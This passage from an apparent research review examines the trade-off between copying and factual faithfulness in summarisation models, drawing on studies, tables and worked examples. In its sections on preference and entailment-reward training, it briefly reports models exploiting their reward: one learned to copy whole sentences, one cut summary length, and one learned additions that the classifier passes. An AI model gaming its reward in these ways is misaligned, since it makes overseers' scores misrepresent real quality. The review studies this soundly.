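Claude Opus 5 copied passages almost perfectly, but its own sentences often contained details that the quotations didn't support. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted gave the dose and not the week. Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the guideline sections that the model had read. When a judge searched those sections, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1 percent, so the model had mostly quoted too little rather than made things up. A summary made only of quotations would avoid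 this problem because it would have no claims of its own to support.

Two smaller checks also found accurate copying. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to back its claims about interview transcripts with exact quotations, and a program found no violations in either of two audits. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) traced all 21 quotations in a sample to the original interviews. In at least one other quotation, the model had shortened the text with an ellipsis. People also shorten quotations this way, but doing so carries the same risk as copying parts of sentences in any extractive system.

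Exact copying is therefore now common among strong models, but not among all models in use. A program can enforce it in several ways. The team working on Slovak judgments located each extract in the source and replaced the model's version with the original text. Amar and colleagues did the same, and discarded any extract that differed from its closest match by more than 15 percent of its length or by more than ten tokens. If a developer controls decoding, the program can also block any token that would depart from the source.

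Another approach is to number the sentences and have the model return only the numbers. A program then copies the sentences, so the model can't change the text, but it can still choose badly. *LaMSUM* (2024) tried this, and when asked for the best 50 sentences out of 100, for example, models returned all the odd-numbered or all the even-numbered ones rather than making a real selection.

Choosing the right sentences remains difficult even for newer systems. *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's selections had lower ROUGE scores than those of trained extractive systems, but did better when a language model was the judge. The lower scores may not show that ChatGPT's selections were worse, since the ROUGE-maximising oracles did badly with human annotators.

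In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to mark which words in a passage from a research paper answer a query, then compared its selections directly with those of human annotators. Like BERTSum, the classifier only labels existing text, so it can't alter a word. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of the classifier's chosen words that annotators also chose and the share of the annotators' words that the classifier found. The classifier scored 53.6 out of 100, while the best of the much larger language models they tested scored 48.7.

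The test used only 20 queries and 100 passages, so the lead is uncertain. The task is difficult partly because the right amount to copy varies widely. For one query about parsing algorithms, the annotators kept a single 92-character sentence from a 4,700-character passage, but they kept about three-quarters of another passage.

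## Does more faithful simply mean more copied?

Pegasus-large ranked first for consistency among 21 models, largely because it behaved like an extractive summariser. Any method of reducing hallucination could succeed in the same way, by making a model copy more. Some users would be happy with that, but it wouldn't make the model better at writing abstractive summaries. Researchers have to measure copying as well as faithfulness to find out what a method has improved.

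### Coverage and density

The two standard measures come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*. A program reads the summary from the first word and, at each position, looks for the longest run of words that also occurs in the source. It marks that run as copied and carries on after it. If even the next word is missing from the source, the program marks that word as new. Where |f| is the length of a copied run and |S| the number of words in the summary,

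coverage = (1/|S|) × Σ |f|

density = (1/|S|) × Σ |f|²

with both sums running over all the copied runs. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that come from the source. Density is the average length of the run to which each word belongs, with new words counting as zero.

Suppose a ten-word summary contains copied runs of 4, 2 and 1 words. Its coverage is (4 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.7 and its density is (16 + 4 + 1)/10 = 2.1. A ten-word sentence copied whole has a coverage of 1 and a density of 10. If the same ten words came from ten separate places in the source, coverage would still be 1 but density would drop to 1.

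Neither measure accounts for meaning. A model could join two three-word runs from the swimming pool story to write "The council voted against the closure". That false summary has a coverage of 1 and a density of 3, while the faithful summary "Councillors decided to shut the baths" scores 0.5 on both. Grusky and colleagues also warn that copied words in a new order can express ideas the article doesn't contain.

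### Less copying, more errors

Durmus and colleagues were among the first to compare copying with faithfulness across several models. They excluded summary sentences copied exactly from all or part of a source sentence, then had annotators judge whether 200 of the remaining sentences from each model were faithful. The faithfulness score is the average share of annotators who called a sentence faithful. New phrases are three-word sequences that don't occur in the source.

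| Model | Trained on | New phrases (%) | Faithfulness score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, which can copy source words | CNN/Daily Mail | 13 | 70 |
| FastRL, which selects sentences and rewrites them | CNN/Daily Mail | 50 | 68 |
| BottomUp, which selects words first | CNN/Daily Mail | 42 | 64 |
| BERTSum, abstractive version | CNN/Daily Mail | 39 | 95 |
| Pointer-generator | XSum | 97 | 40 |
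| TConvS2S | XSum | 99 | 39 |
| BERTSum, abstractive version | XSum | 98 | 61 |

The models trained on XSum reword far more and are far less faithful. Annotators also agreed with each other less about XSum sentences, so errors in heavily reworded text seem harder for people to spot.

The pattern is weaker within CNN/Daily Mail. BERTSum used three times as many new phrases as the pointer-generator and still scored 25 points higher. Much of that gap arises because the scores omit copied sentences, which made up about 70 percent of the pointer-generator's sentences. If all of those copies were faithful, the pointer-generator's overall score would be about 91.

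Comparing datasets also fails to isolate the effect of copying, because a model trained on XSum's references learns to guess as well as to reword. A cleaner test would be to vary only how much a single trained model copies.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, did this by adjusting BART's decoding. For each copied run f, their program multiplies the probability of the summary by

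2^(−|f|²/h²)

where h is the length of run that halves the probability. The squares make long runs much more costly than short ones, as they do in density. With h set to 4, the ten-word summary with runs of 4, 2 and 1 keeps 40 percent of its original probability, while the sentence copied whole keeps about 1 percent. Using the inverse of the formula rewards copying instead.

Annotators then judged one sentence from each summary against the source. The table gives results for BART models trained on CNN/Daily Mail and on Multi-News, where each summary covers a group of related articles. The rewording score runs from 0 (everything copied) to 100 (nothing copied).

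| Decoding | CNN/Daily Mail: rewording | CNN/Daily Mail: faithful (%) | Multi-News: rewording | Multi-News: faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rewarded | 9.7 | 94.8 | 26.8 | 82.2 |
| No adjustment | 17.6 | 91.2 | 37.0 | 73.5 |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 43.5 | 87.0 | 56.1 | 68.5 |
| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 70.8 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 53.5 |

In both cases faithfulness fell at every step, though the model and the articles stayed the same. One article reports that a zoo's panda cub "made his debut Wednesday" in a five-minute live stream. A heavily reworded summary wrongly says that the cub was born on Wednesday and that the live-streamed birth "lasted just five minutes".

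This is good evidence that making a model copy less can make it less faithful. It probably overstates how much rewording reduces faithfulness in general, because the penalty pushes the model towards less likely words, whereas a model that had learned to paraphrase well would reword without a penalty. The amount of copying also doesn't fully explain the differences in faithfulness here. At a rewording score of 50, the trend lines give 84 percent faithful for CNN/Daily Mail and 69 percent for Multi-News.

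### A control curve

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, worked out how faithful to expect a model to be, given how much it copies. Their main news dataset was Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a story. They sorted the training headlines by coverage into four groups of over 900,000 each and trained a separate BART model on each group. Three annotators then judged 200 headlines from each model.

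Plotting the four models' faithfulness against their coverage gives a control curve, which estimates how much faithfulness a model could achieve just by training on references that copy more. A new method improves what Ladhak and colleagues call effective faithfulness only if it lies above this curve. The last column below gives the curve's value at each system's coverage, interpolated linearly between the four points.

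| System | Coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Control curve at that coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, least copied references | 50.25 | 71.83 | |
| BART, second group | 60.57 | 79.50 | |
| BART, third group | 73.64 | 86.67 | |
| BART, most copied references | 86.94 | 89.17 | |
| BART, all references | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.8 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 81.7 |
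| Oracle | 63.55 | 98.00 | 81.1 |

Loss truncation, which ignores the training examples that a model predicts least accurately, scored 3.8 points higher on faithfulness than ordinary BART. But it also copied more and fell slightly below the curve, so training on more heavily copied references would have done at least as well. A method that trained only on the words a detector classified as supported also fell below the curve on Gigaword, but was above it on a collection of how-to articles.

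Ladhak and colleagues conclude that such methods improve faithfulness mainly by copying more. Their figures don't quite support that for loss truncation. The curve rises by only about 0.6 points between the coverage of ordinary BART and that of loss truncation, so extra copying explains a small part of the 3.8-point gain. Ordinary BART was a weak baseline. BART trained on the third group alone, about a quarter of the data, copied less than ordinary BART and was still more faithful.

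The curve's slope is also hard to interpret. Coverage falls equally for an invented "Thursday" and an accurate synonym, because the source contains neither word. The headlines with the least copying probably include more unsupported ones. If so, the model trained on them learned to add facts as well as to reword, and bad references would explain some of the apparent drop in faithfulness from abstraction.

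### Choosing among several summaries

To improve on the curve, Ladhak and colleagues had all four BART models write a headline for each story. They trained FactCC, a classifier that scores consistency, on their annotators' judgements, and tested it only on stories it hadn't seen in training. Their selector then picks the least copied headline whose consistency score is above a set threshold.

Compared with ordinary BART, the selector had 11.5 points less coverage and was 0.8 points more faithful, which put it about 2.5 points above the curve. The other five settings were also above the curve, one of them only just. However, all the settings chose from the same candidates, and with 200 stories a gap of two or three points could be partly luck.

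In one how-to example, the less copied summary covers the article's advice better. The article tells people with bowel disease to drink eight glasses of water a day, and sports or rehydration drinks after a severe attack. Ordinary BART wrote "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated", while the selector chose a version with "fluids" in place of "water", which includes the other drinks too.

The oracle in the table also selects headlines, but uses the annotators' verdicts instead of the classifier's. It reached 98 percent faithfulness at a coverage of 63.55, compared with about 81 percent on the control curve at the same coverage. For almost every story, at least one of the four models had written a faithful headline, often with plenty of new wording. The oracle's score is somewhat inflated because it chose headlines using the same votes that determined the score. Even so, the 17-point gap is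 too large for a fixed trade-off between copying and faithfulness to explain. Less copying tends to bring more errors, but a system that can detect the errors can avoid many of them.

### A model that people rewarded for copying

The OpenAI researchers behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* set out to train an abstractive summariser and got a copier. They began with GPT-2, an early language model, and showed paid labellers four summaries at a time. From 60,000 of the labellers' choices, a second network learned to give any summary y of a text x a score r(x, y). Reinforcement learning then adjusted the summariser to increase

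r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where π is the model in training and ρ the original. The second term, weighted by β, discourages the model from drifting too far from its original writing. Nothing in the formula mentions copying.

The trained model nevertheless copied whole sentences most of the time on Reddit posts and almost always on news, though it was selective about what it copied. On news it began with the article's first three words 78 percent of the time, but only 1 percent when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The original GPT-2 also tended to skip such openings, so the model may not have learned this from the labellers.

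The researchers checked 30 of its summaries from each collection and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news. For a model trained on reference summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, and its errors often came from swapping names or merging sentences that didn't belong together. A version trained first on the references and then on the labellers' preferences copied whole sentences only 6 percent of the time on Reddit and 30 percent on news, and 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate. The same kind of reward therefore did little for accuracy when the model kept paraphrasing.

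One of the paper's two explanations is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. GPT-2 already copied sometimes, and was accurate when it did, so the training reinforced copying.

That doesn't explain why labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. They chose the first three sentences of the source over the model's summary 55 and 60 percent of the time, respectively. The researchers suspect that some labellers checked mainly for copying, since a match with the source is quick to find and seems to guarantee accuracy. Labels arrived continuously during training, which made quality control harder, and the researchers didn't catch the problem in time.

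The labellers may also have had better reasons for preferring copied sentences. Some of CNN/Daily Mail's reference summaries are unfaithful, so this preference was sometimes right. Anyone training a summariser on human preferences may not be able to tell from the scores whether they are rewarding accuracy or copying.

### Do current models face the same trade-off?

Rewording is less closely linked to error in large language models than in earlier summarisation models. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had nine models summarise 225 texts, from news and medical papers to meetings, and asked people to check every summary sentence. On average, 96 to 97 percent of sentences from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 were faithful, compared with 84 percent for BART. As a group, these three large models also used more new wording than the older and open models. Within the three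 models' summaries, the researchers found no statistical relationship between new wording and faithfulness.

A relationship would have been hard to detect, though, because so few sentences contained errors. The annotators also saw verdicts and reasons from an automatic checker, Claude 2.1, which was one of the models under test. These may have influenced their judgements, although they rejected about a fifth of the errors it flagged.

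Other results suggest that copying still helps. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares six models' answers to 839 questions about supplied texts. The models with higher coverage and density tended to hallucinate less. This is only suggestive, because there were just six models and they differ in many ways, so Long and colleagues also wrote prompts that make a single model copy more.

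With an ordinary prompt asking for citations, DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, scored an average of 75 for faithfulness. A prompt that made it select source sentences and put them in order raised the score to 91 but made the answers less fluent. A less strict method, in which the model revised its answer in response to comments on copying, relevance and fluency, scored 89 and produced more fluent answers than the ordinary prompt. These faithfulness scores came from automatic entailment checks, which favour copied text, so human judges might have found a smaller gain.

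They then trained small models to prefer the copied answers. After training on only 365 examples, Llama 3 8B was tested on questions where the supplied text contradicts common knowledge. It gave the answer in the text 93 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the best rival method. But copying may not be the only reason for this result, because the preferred training answers also ended with the correct answer where one was available, while some rejected answers ended with a wrong one.

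*BLooP* (2026) describes a decoding method for summarisation that encourages a language model to reuse pairs of adjacent words from the source. It improved faithfulness by both human and automatic measures, and readers found the summaries no harder to read. However, the summaries became less original. On CNN/Daily Mail, the share of the references' new words that Llama also produced fell from 4 to 2 percent. The paper presents this as a modest loss for a substantial gain, which is fair if the user wants accuracy, but by the standard of the control curve, the result doesn't show whether the model got any better at paraphrasing.

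*SAUCE* (2026), which compares language models on summaries of translated conversations, reports at least one apparent exception. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stayed close to the wording of its source but had the lowest faithfulness score of the models tested, below even that of a smaller model derived from it. The paper's own automatic measure also gives lower scores for misspellings, so the result may not be due to hallucination alone.

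Today's models still copy more than people do, at least in some tasks. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that researchers summarising scientific papers in a sentence or so used more new words than any of the language models tested. On CNN/Daily Mail, according to *SCURank* (2026), small models trained to imitate large ones have higher coverage and density than both the large models and human writers. Low error rates in recent models could therefore still be partly due to copying. Measuring how much would require a control curve, and a search found none for models released in 2025 or 2026.

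### Copied text is quicker to check

Even a perfectly faithful paraphrase has a disadvantage, because the reader can't find it in the source by searching for its words. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured this cost. Their task was answering questions from web pages and other texts, which resembles summarising several sources at once. They defined five kinds of answer:

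- Extractive answers are passages from the sources.
- Quoted answers join exact quotations with a few linking words.
- Paraphrased answers reword the quotations but keep all their information.
- Entailed answers may drop information or draw conclusions, but add nothing that the quotations don't support.
- Abstractive answers may add claims of their own.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers and then rewrote them into the three freer kinds, so all four kinds started from the same material. For comparison, the researchers added Google's Gemini, as it stood in August and September 2024, and a system in which GPT-4 answered from memory and another program then looked for citations. Thirty-one annotators judged answers to 480 questions, including ordinary web searches, requests for medical advice and questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

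| Kind of answer | Average length in words | Sentences not fully supported by their citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 10 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 11 |
| Entailed | 33 | 15 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 24 |
| GPT-4 with citations found afterwards | 34 | 57 |
| Gemini | 48 | 83 |

The last column measures how often a reader who wanted to check a sentence would have been left without enough evidence. This is different from hallucination, since most of Gemini's failures were sentences with no citation at all, and many of those may have been true.

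Annotators took over 40 percent longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, although the two carried the same information. For GPT-4 with citations found afterwards, checking took about three times as long. These times are per sentence, and the entailed answers had a little over half as many sentences as the quoted ones, so a reader checking a whole entailed answer would make up some of the extra time.

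Readers nonetheless found the freer answers more useful. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four quotations about the films and their directors and left the reader to work out the conclusion. The entailed answer began with "No" and gave the two nationalities. About half of the quoted answers to such questions that scored below the top mark for usefulness left the conclusion to the reader in this way. For medical questions, the usual complaint was length.

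Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation where mistakes have serious consequences and the sources' wording already suits the reader, as when a lawyer searches case documents. Simplifying a medical record for a patient is harder, because the patient needs both new wording and a way to check it. In that case, how easily a reader can spot a failure matters as well as how many failures there are. When a quoted sentence lacked support, it usually had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. Two-thirds of the failures in entailed answers had a citation that supported part of the sentence, so a reader would have to compare the sentence with the source to notice that the rest was unsupported.

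## Can a model rewrite its source without adding to it?

Quotation doesn't suit every reader, so researchers have looked for ways to let a model reword its source without adding to it. Some methods change how the model chooses words or the material it writes from, some change its training, and others check the finished summary.

### Copying single words

A plain sequence-to-sequence model picks every word from a fixed vocabulary. It can't write a name that isn't in the vocabulary, and it often replaces a rare word with a common one. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives an example from a CNN article about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency. The article reports that he was confident his administration could "thwart criminals and others contributing to nigeria's instability". The plain model wrote that the administration could "destabilize nigeria's economy",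 and put a marker for unknown words where his name should have been.

Their pointer-generator network can also copy words from the source. At each step, attention gives every source word i a weight aᵢ, and the weights add up to one. The network also computes p_gen, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much it relies on its vocabulary. The probability of a word w is then

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × Σ aᵢ

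where the sum runs over every place in the source where w occurs.

Suppose the network is summarising the swimming pool story and has written "The council will close the". With invented numbers and p_gen at 0.2, three candidates for the next word might score as follows:

| Next word | Vocabulary probability | Attention on the word in the source | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| library | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |
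| pool | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Mill | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Without copying, the model would write "library". With it, "Mill" wins as long as p_gen stays below about 0.6.

When the network wrote its own summaries, p_gen averaged 0.17, so it mostly copied. The best version copied whole source sentences 35 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent for the human references. Part of its accuracy therefore came from behaving like an extractive summariser.

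A model can copy the right words and still combine them incorrectly. One version of the network wrote that Buhari planned to "aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". See and colleagues describe this summary as accurate but repetitive, but the article connects the northeast with violence by the armed group Boko Haram, and corruption with the country as a whole. The formula has no term for whether two copied words belong together. From the swimming pool story, the network could write "A petition gathered £2 million" using only source words. This fits Maynez and colleagues' count on XSum, where a pointer-generator had the most intrinsic errors. The pointer-generator can also invent words, as it did when it wrote "Nigel Goldsmith".

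Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, looked at summary sentences that combine two source sentences. They asked crowd workers to judge the output of five models on CNN/Daily Mail. On average, 62 percent of these sentences were faithful, compared with 88 percent of the human-written ones. The result depended heavily on how the model had joined the two sentences:

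| How the model joined the source sentences | Faithful (%) |
|---|---|
| Put pieces of similar length side by side | 83 |
| Put a long piece next to a short one | 69 |
| Replaced a pronoun or description with one from the other sentence | 53 |
| Any other way | 25 |

The pointer-generator did best of the five models, at 77 percent, but only 6 percent of its sentences combined two source sentences, compared with 32 percent in the human references. The network therefore rarely did the difficult part of the task. A related model that first selects which words to copy scored only 57 percent. Lebanoff and colleagues suspect that it joined pieces that didn't belong together. The workers often disagreed, so small differences between models mean little.

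### Selecting passages before writing

A model can also select whole passages and then write only from those. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the work into three steps:

1. The model copies out the passages worth including. A program finds them in the source and drops any that it can't match.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence it will write, and puts the groups in order.
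3. The model writes each sentence from its group of passages and the sentences it has already written.

Each group also serves as the citation for its sentence, so a reader knows where to check it.

The researchers tested this with Google's Gemini on two tasks, summarising several news articles together and answering questions from documents. For comparison, Gemini also wrote text in the ordinary way, citing whole documents. Annotators judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence.

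| Method | Summaries: supported sentences (%) | Summaries: checking time (seconds) | Answers: supported sentences (%) | Answers: checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing whole documents | 89.3 | 47 | 87.6 | 59 |
| Selecting passages first | 79.9 | 22 | 94.4 | 35 |

Summaries written by selecting passages first scored lower on faithfulness, but their sentences were checked against much less text. By the automatic count for summaries, the new method cited an average of 75 tokens per sentence, compared with 844 for the ordinary method. A sentence can include details from outside its cited text and still be faithful to the source. About 42 percent of the 109 sentences that failed were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the cited text or in an adjacent one. Testing whether selecting first reduces hallucination would require checking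 both methods' sentences against the full source.

Details from neighbouring sentences can enter the output because, in the third step, the model receives the documents with the chosen passages highlighted. Hiding the unhighlighted text would stop this but would also remove context. For example, "She received a standing ovation" doesn't identify "she" on its own.

Worledge and colleagues came closer to that stricter design by having GPT-4 rewrite its quoted answers without seeing the web pages again. The share of sentences without full support barely rose when GPT-4 kept all the information, and rose somewhat more when it condensed the answers. GPT-4 also had to match its new sentences to the quotations, so some of the increase may come from bad citations.

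Selecting passages from the source doesn't prevent false connections between them either. A model could write that the pool closed because of the cost of its roof when the source doesn't support that link, and the citation would look convincing because both passages are real.

### Rewarding summaries that the source supports

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a model with a reward for summaries that the source supports. They started with T5, a sequence-to-sequence model with 11 billion parameters, and trained it on XSum in the usual way. The model then wrote its own summaries, an entailment classifier scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to increase

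(1 − α) × log P(article x entails summary y) − α × log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the model in training and π₀ the original. As in OpenAI's training on human preferences, the second term keeps the model close to its original writing. A smaller α gives the entailment score more weight.

| Measure | Original model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that the classifier passed (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
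| Summaries that people found supported (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Coverage (%) | 68.9 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The α = 0.1 version doubled the share of summaries that people found supported. For comparison, they found support for 23.6 percent of the BBC's own opening sentences. (The human ratings cover 100 articles, and the two trained versions also differ in how randomly they choose words.)

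Roit and colleagues also measured copying, which few such studies do. Coverage rose by six percentage points, but density stayed below 1, so the model wasn't copying long phrases. Multiplying length by coverage gives a rough count of the words taken from the article. The original model used about 15 words from the article and 6.7 of its own, while the α = 0.1 version used 13.3 and 4.4. Coverage rose because the model used fewer new words, not because it copied more. Extra copying is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, though only a control curve could settle the question.

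The researchers also looked at 60 cases in which the classifier changed its verdict on a summary as training went on, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had left out a detail such as a place or a time. In 13 it had become less specific, for example by writing that astronauts had "returned to Earth" rather than "landed in Florida". Readers didn't seem to miss the lost details, judging that 78 percent of the α = 0.1 summaries contained the important information, compared with 62 percent of the original model's.

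The large gap between the classifier's verdicts and people's is a more serious problem. A model that trains against a classifier learns to write what the classifier accepts, including errors the classifier can't detect. Most of the summaries that people rejected had a small addition, such as a name, number or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't mention his job. Roit and colleagues treat the title as correct, though he was probably the American ambassador to Ireland. They suggest that the classifier passed such additions because it relied on its stored knowledge instead of the article.

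Small models can also exploit the reward. A version of T5 with 220 million parameters raised its entailment score by cutting its summaries to about half the length of the references.

### Training on pairs of summaries

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, score summaries with two automatic measures instead of a single classifier. Their model writes two very similar summaries of each source, and they keep the pair only if both measures score the same summary higher. This removes about a third of the pairs. Training then makes the higher-scoring summary more probable relative to the other. Because the wording is so similar, the model should learn mainly from differences in the facts.

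The table gives scores on a third automatic measure of support, which the researchers did not use to choose between summaries.

| Model | XSum, before | XSum, after | Reddit posts, before | Reddit posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

BART gained far more on XSum than the two language models did, because it had learned from XSum's references to add details. The language models had never trained on those references, so they had less to unlearn. This kind of training may therefore help current models only a little.

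It also has a drawback. When GPT-4o mini compared the XSum summaries for overall quality, it chose the newly trained model's only 42 percent of the time for Llama and 39 percent for DeepSeek. The summaries it chose had more detail. Ye and colleagues think their models, like Roit and colleagues' model, make fewer mistakes by leaving out details. Their main results include no measure of length or copying, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from writing less.

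The same experiments suggest that ordinary preference training does not necessarily reduce hallucination. On Reddit posts, training on people's general preferences lowered BART's support score from 84.9 to 73.1 and Llama's from 91.4 to 90.2. Those preferences reflected overall quality, not accuracy in particular. Preference training therefore seems to improve faithfulness only if the preferences depend on faithfulness.

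### Checking each claim

A program can check any finished summary, even if the model's developer doesn't expose the model's probabilities. It splits the summary into atomic claims, compares each with the source, and deletes or rewrites any that the source doesn't support.

Suppose a model summarises the swimming pool story like this: "The council will close the Mill Road pool at the end of March. Repairs to the roof would have cost £2 million, and 4,000 local swimmers signed a petition against the closure."

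| Claim | What the source contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The council will close the Mill Road pool at the end of March | The first sentence gives the decision and the last gives the date | Supported |
| Repairs to the roof would have cost £2 million | An officer gave members this figure | Supported |
| 4,000 local swimmers signed a petition against the closure | The petition had 4,000 signatures, but the story doesn't say whose | Unsupported |

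Deleting the third claim removes the invented swimmers, but it also removes the petition. Changing the claim to "a petition against the closure gathered 4,000 signatures" would keep the supported part. However, a model has to write that correction and could make a new mistake, so the program should check the corrected claim too.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can reveal an error that is easy to miss. In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), a summary says that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The sentence makes four claims, one for each side's view of each problem. The expert in the source disagreed only about labour, and said of the weather, "I understand". The claim that experts disagree about the weather is therefore unsupported.

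Splitting can also hide an error. If a summary said the pool closed because of the cost of the roof, a program might split that into one claim about the closure and another about the cost. The source supports both, so the check would miss the unsupported "because".

### How accurate are the checkers?

Factual-error detectors that do well on summaries from older models may do badly on those from newer ones. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine collections of human judgements into a benchmark called AggreFact and sorted the summaries by the type of model that wrote them. They tested nine detectors, four of which used ChatGPT. On CNN/Daily Mail, all nine did worse on the newer models' summaries. Their balanced accuracy averaged about 73 percent for models older than the Transformer, such as the pointer-generator, and about 60 percent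 for BART, Pegasus and T5. Guessing would give 50 percent. The results on XSum were mixed.

Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to the older models' errors, such as repetition, being easier to detect. About 70 percent of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries came from those models, so a single accuracy figure for the whole collection overstates how well a detector works on summaries from newer models. The benchmark contains no summaries by large language models, whose errors may be even harder to detect.

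*MiniCheck* describes a small checker trained on artificial examples. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences taken together. It then rewrote each document without one of those sentences, which usually left the claim unsupported. On a broader benchmark that includes text by language models, the checker's balanced accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for GPT-4. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 claims cost 24 cents with the small checker and 107 dollars with GPT-4.

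Splitting sentences into smaller claims before checking them barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and lowered the small checker's by 1.4 points. Tamber and colleagues found that splitting helped several small detectors but not the strongest language models. GPT-4o averaged at most 73.0 percent when it judged separate claims and 77.4 percent when it judged whole summaries, although the prompts also differed. Splitting is therefore more useful for locating an error than for deciding whether a summary has one.

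Newer models are better at judging whether a source supports a claim. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models on 12 sets of claims using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. GPT-4o scored 76.1, o3 82.1 and GPT-4.1 83.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76.8 without reasoning and 84.4 with it, which suggests that reasoning helps a model check claims, whether or not it helps a model write them. A checker with only 8 billion parameters, trained partly on DeepSeek's explanations, did better overall than o3 and GPT-5.2.

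The improvement is clearest on CNN/Daily Mail summaries by fine-tuned models such as BART and Pegasus, on which the detectors in AggreFact performed poorly. GPT-4o scored 62.3 on these summaries and GPT-5.2 scored 87.9. However, GPT-5.2 may do less well on the subtler errors of the newest models.

Even good judges disagree with people fairly often. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 summary sentences without seeing the models' verdicts. Qwen3 32B, an open model, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29 percent. Some of these disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed both the original labels of hallucination benchmarks and the labels given by language models. The paper concludes that fixed benchmarks are a limited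 test of how well these models detect hallucinations.

### What deleting claims costs

Whether a checker is accurate enough depends on how many errors the summariser makes. Suppose a checker catches 80 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10 percent of supported ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims from a weak summariser and from a strong one if a program deletes every claim the checker rejects.

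| Result | Weak summariser | Strong summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims before the check | 200 | 30 |
| Unsupported claims deleted | 160 | 24 |
| Supported claims deleted by mistake | 80 | 97 |
| Share of remaining claims that are unsupported (%) | 5.3 | 0.7 |

The check cuts the error rate by roughly three-quarters in both cases. But for the strong summariser, four out of five deleted claims are correct, and the summaries lose a tenth of their supported content. That loss may be acceptable if readers can still consult the original. Having a person review the 121 rejected claims would avoid most of it.

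People who reviewed only the rejected claims wouldn't find the six errors that the checker passed. Running the checker again may not find them either, because a checker that shares the summariser's background knowledge can accept the same addition each time. The entailment classifier may have accepted the addition about the ambassador for this reason.
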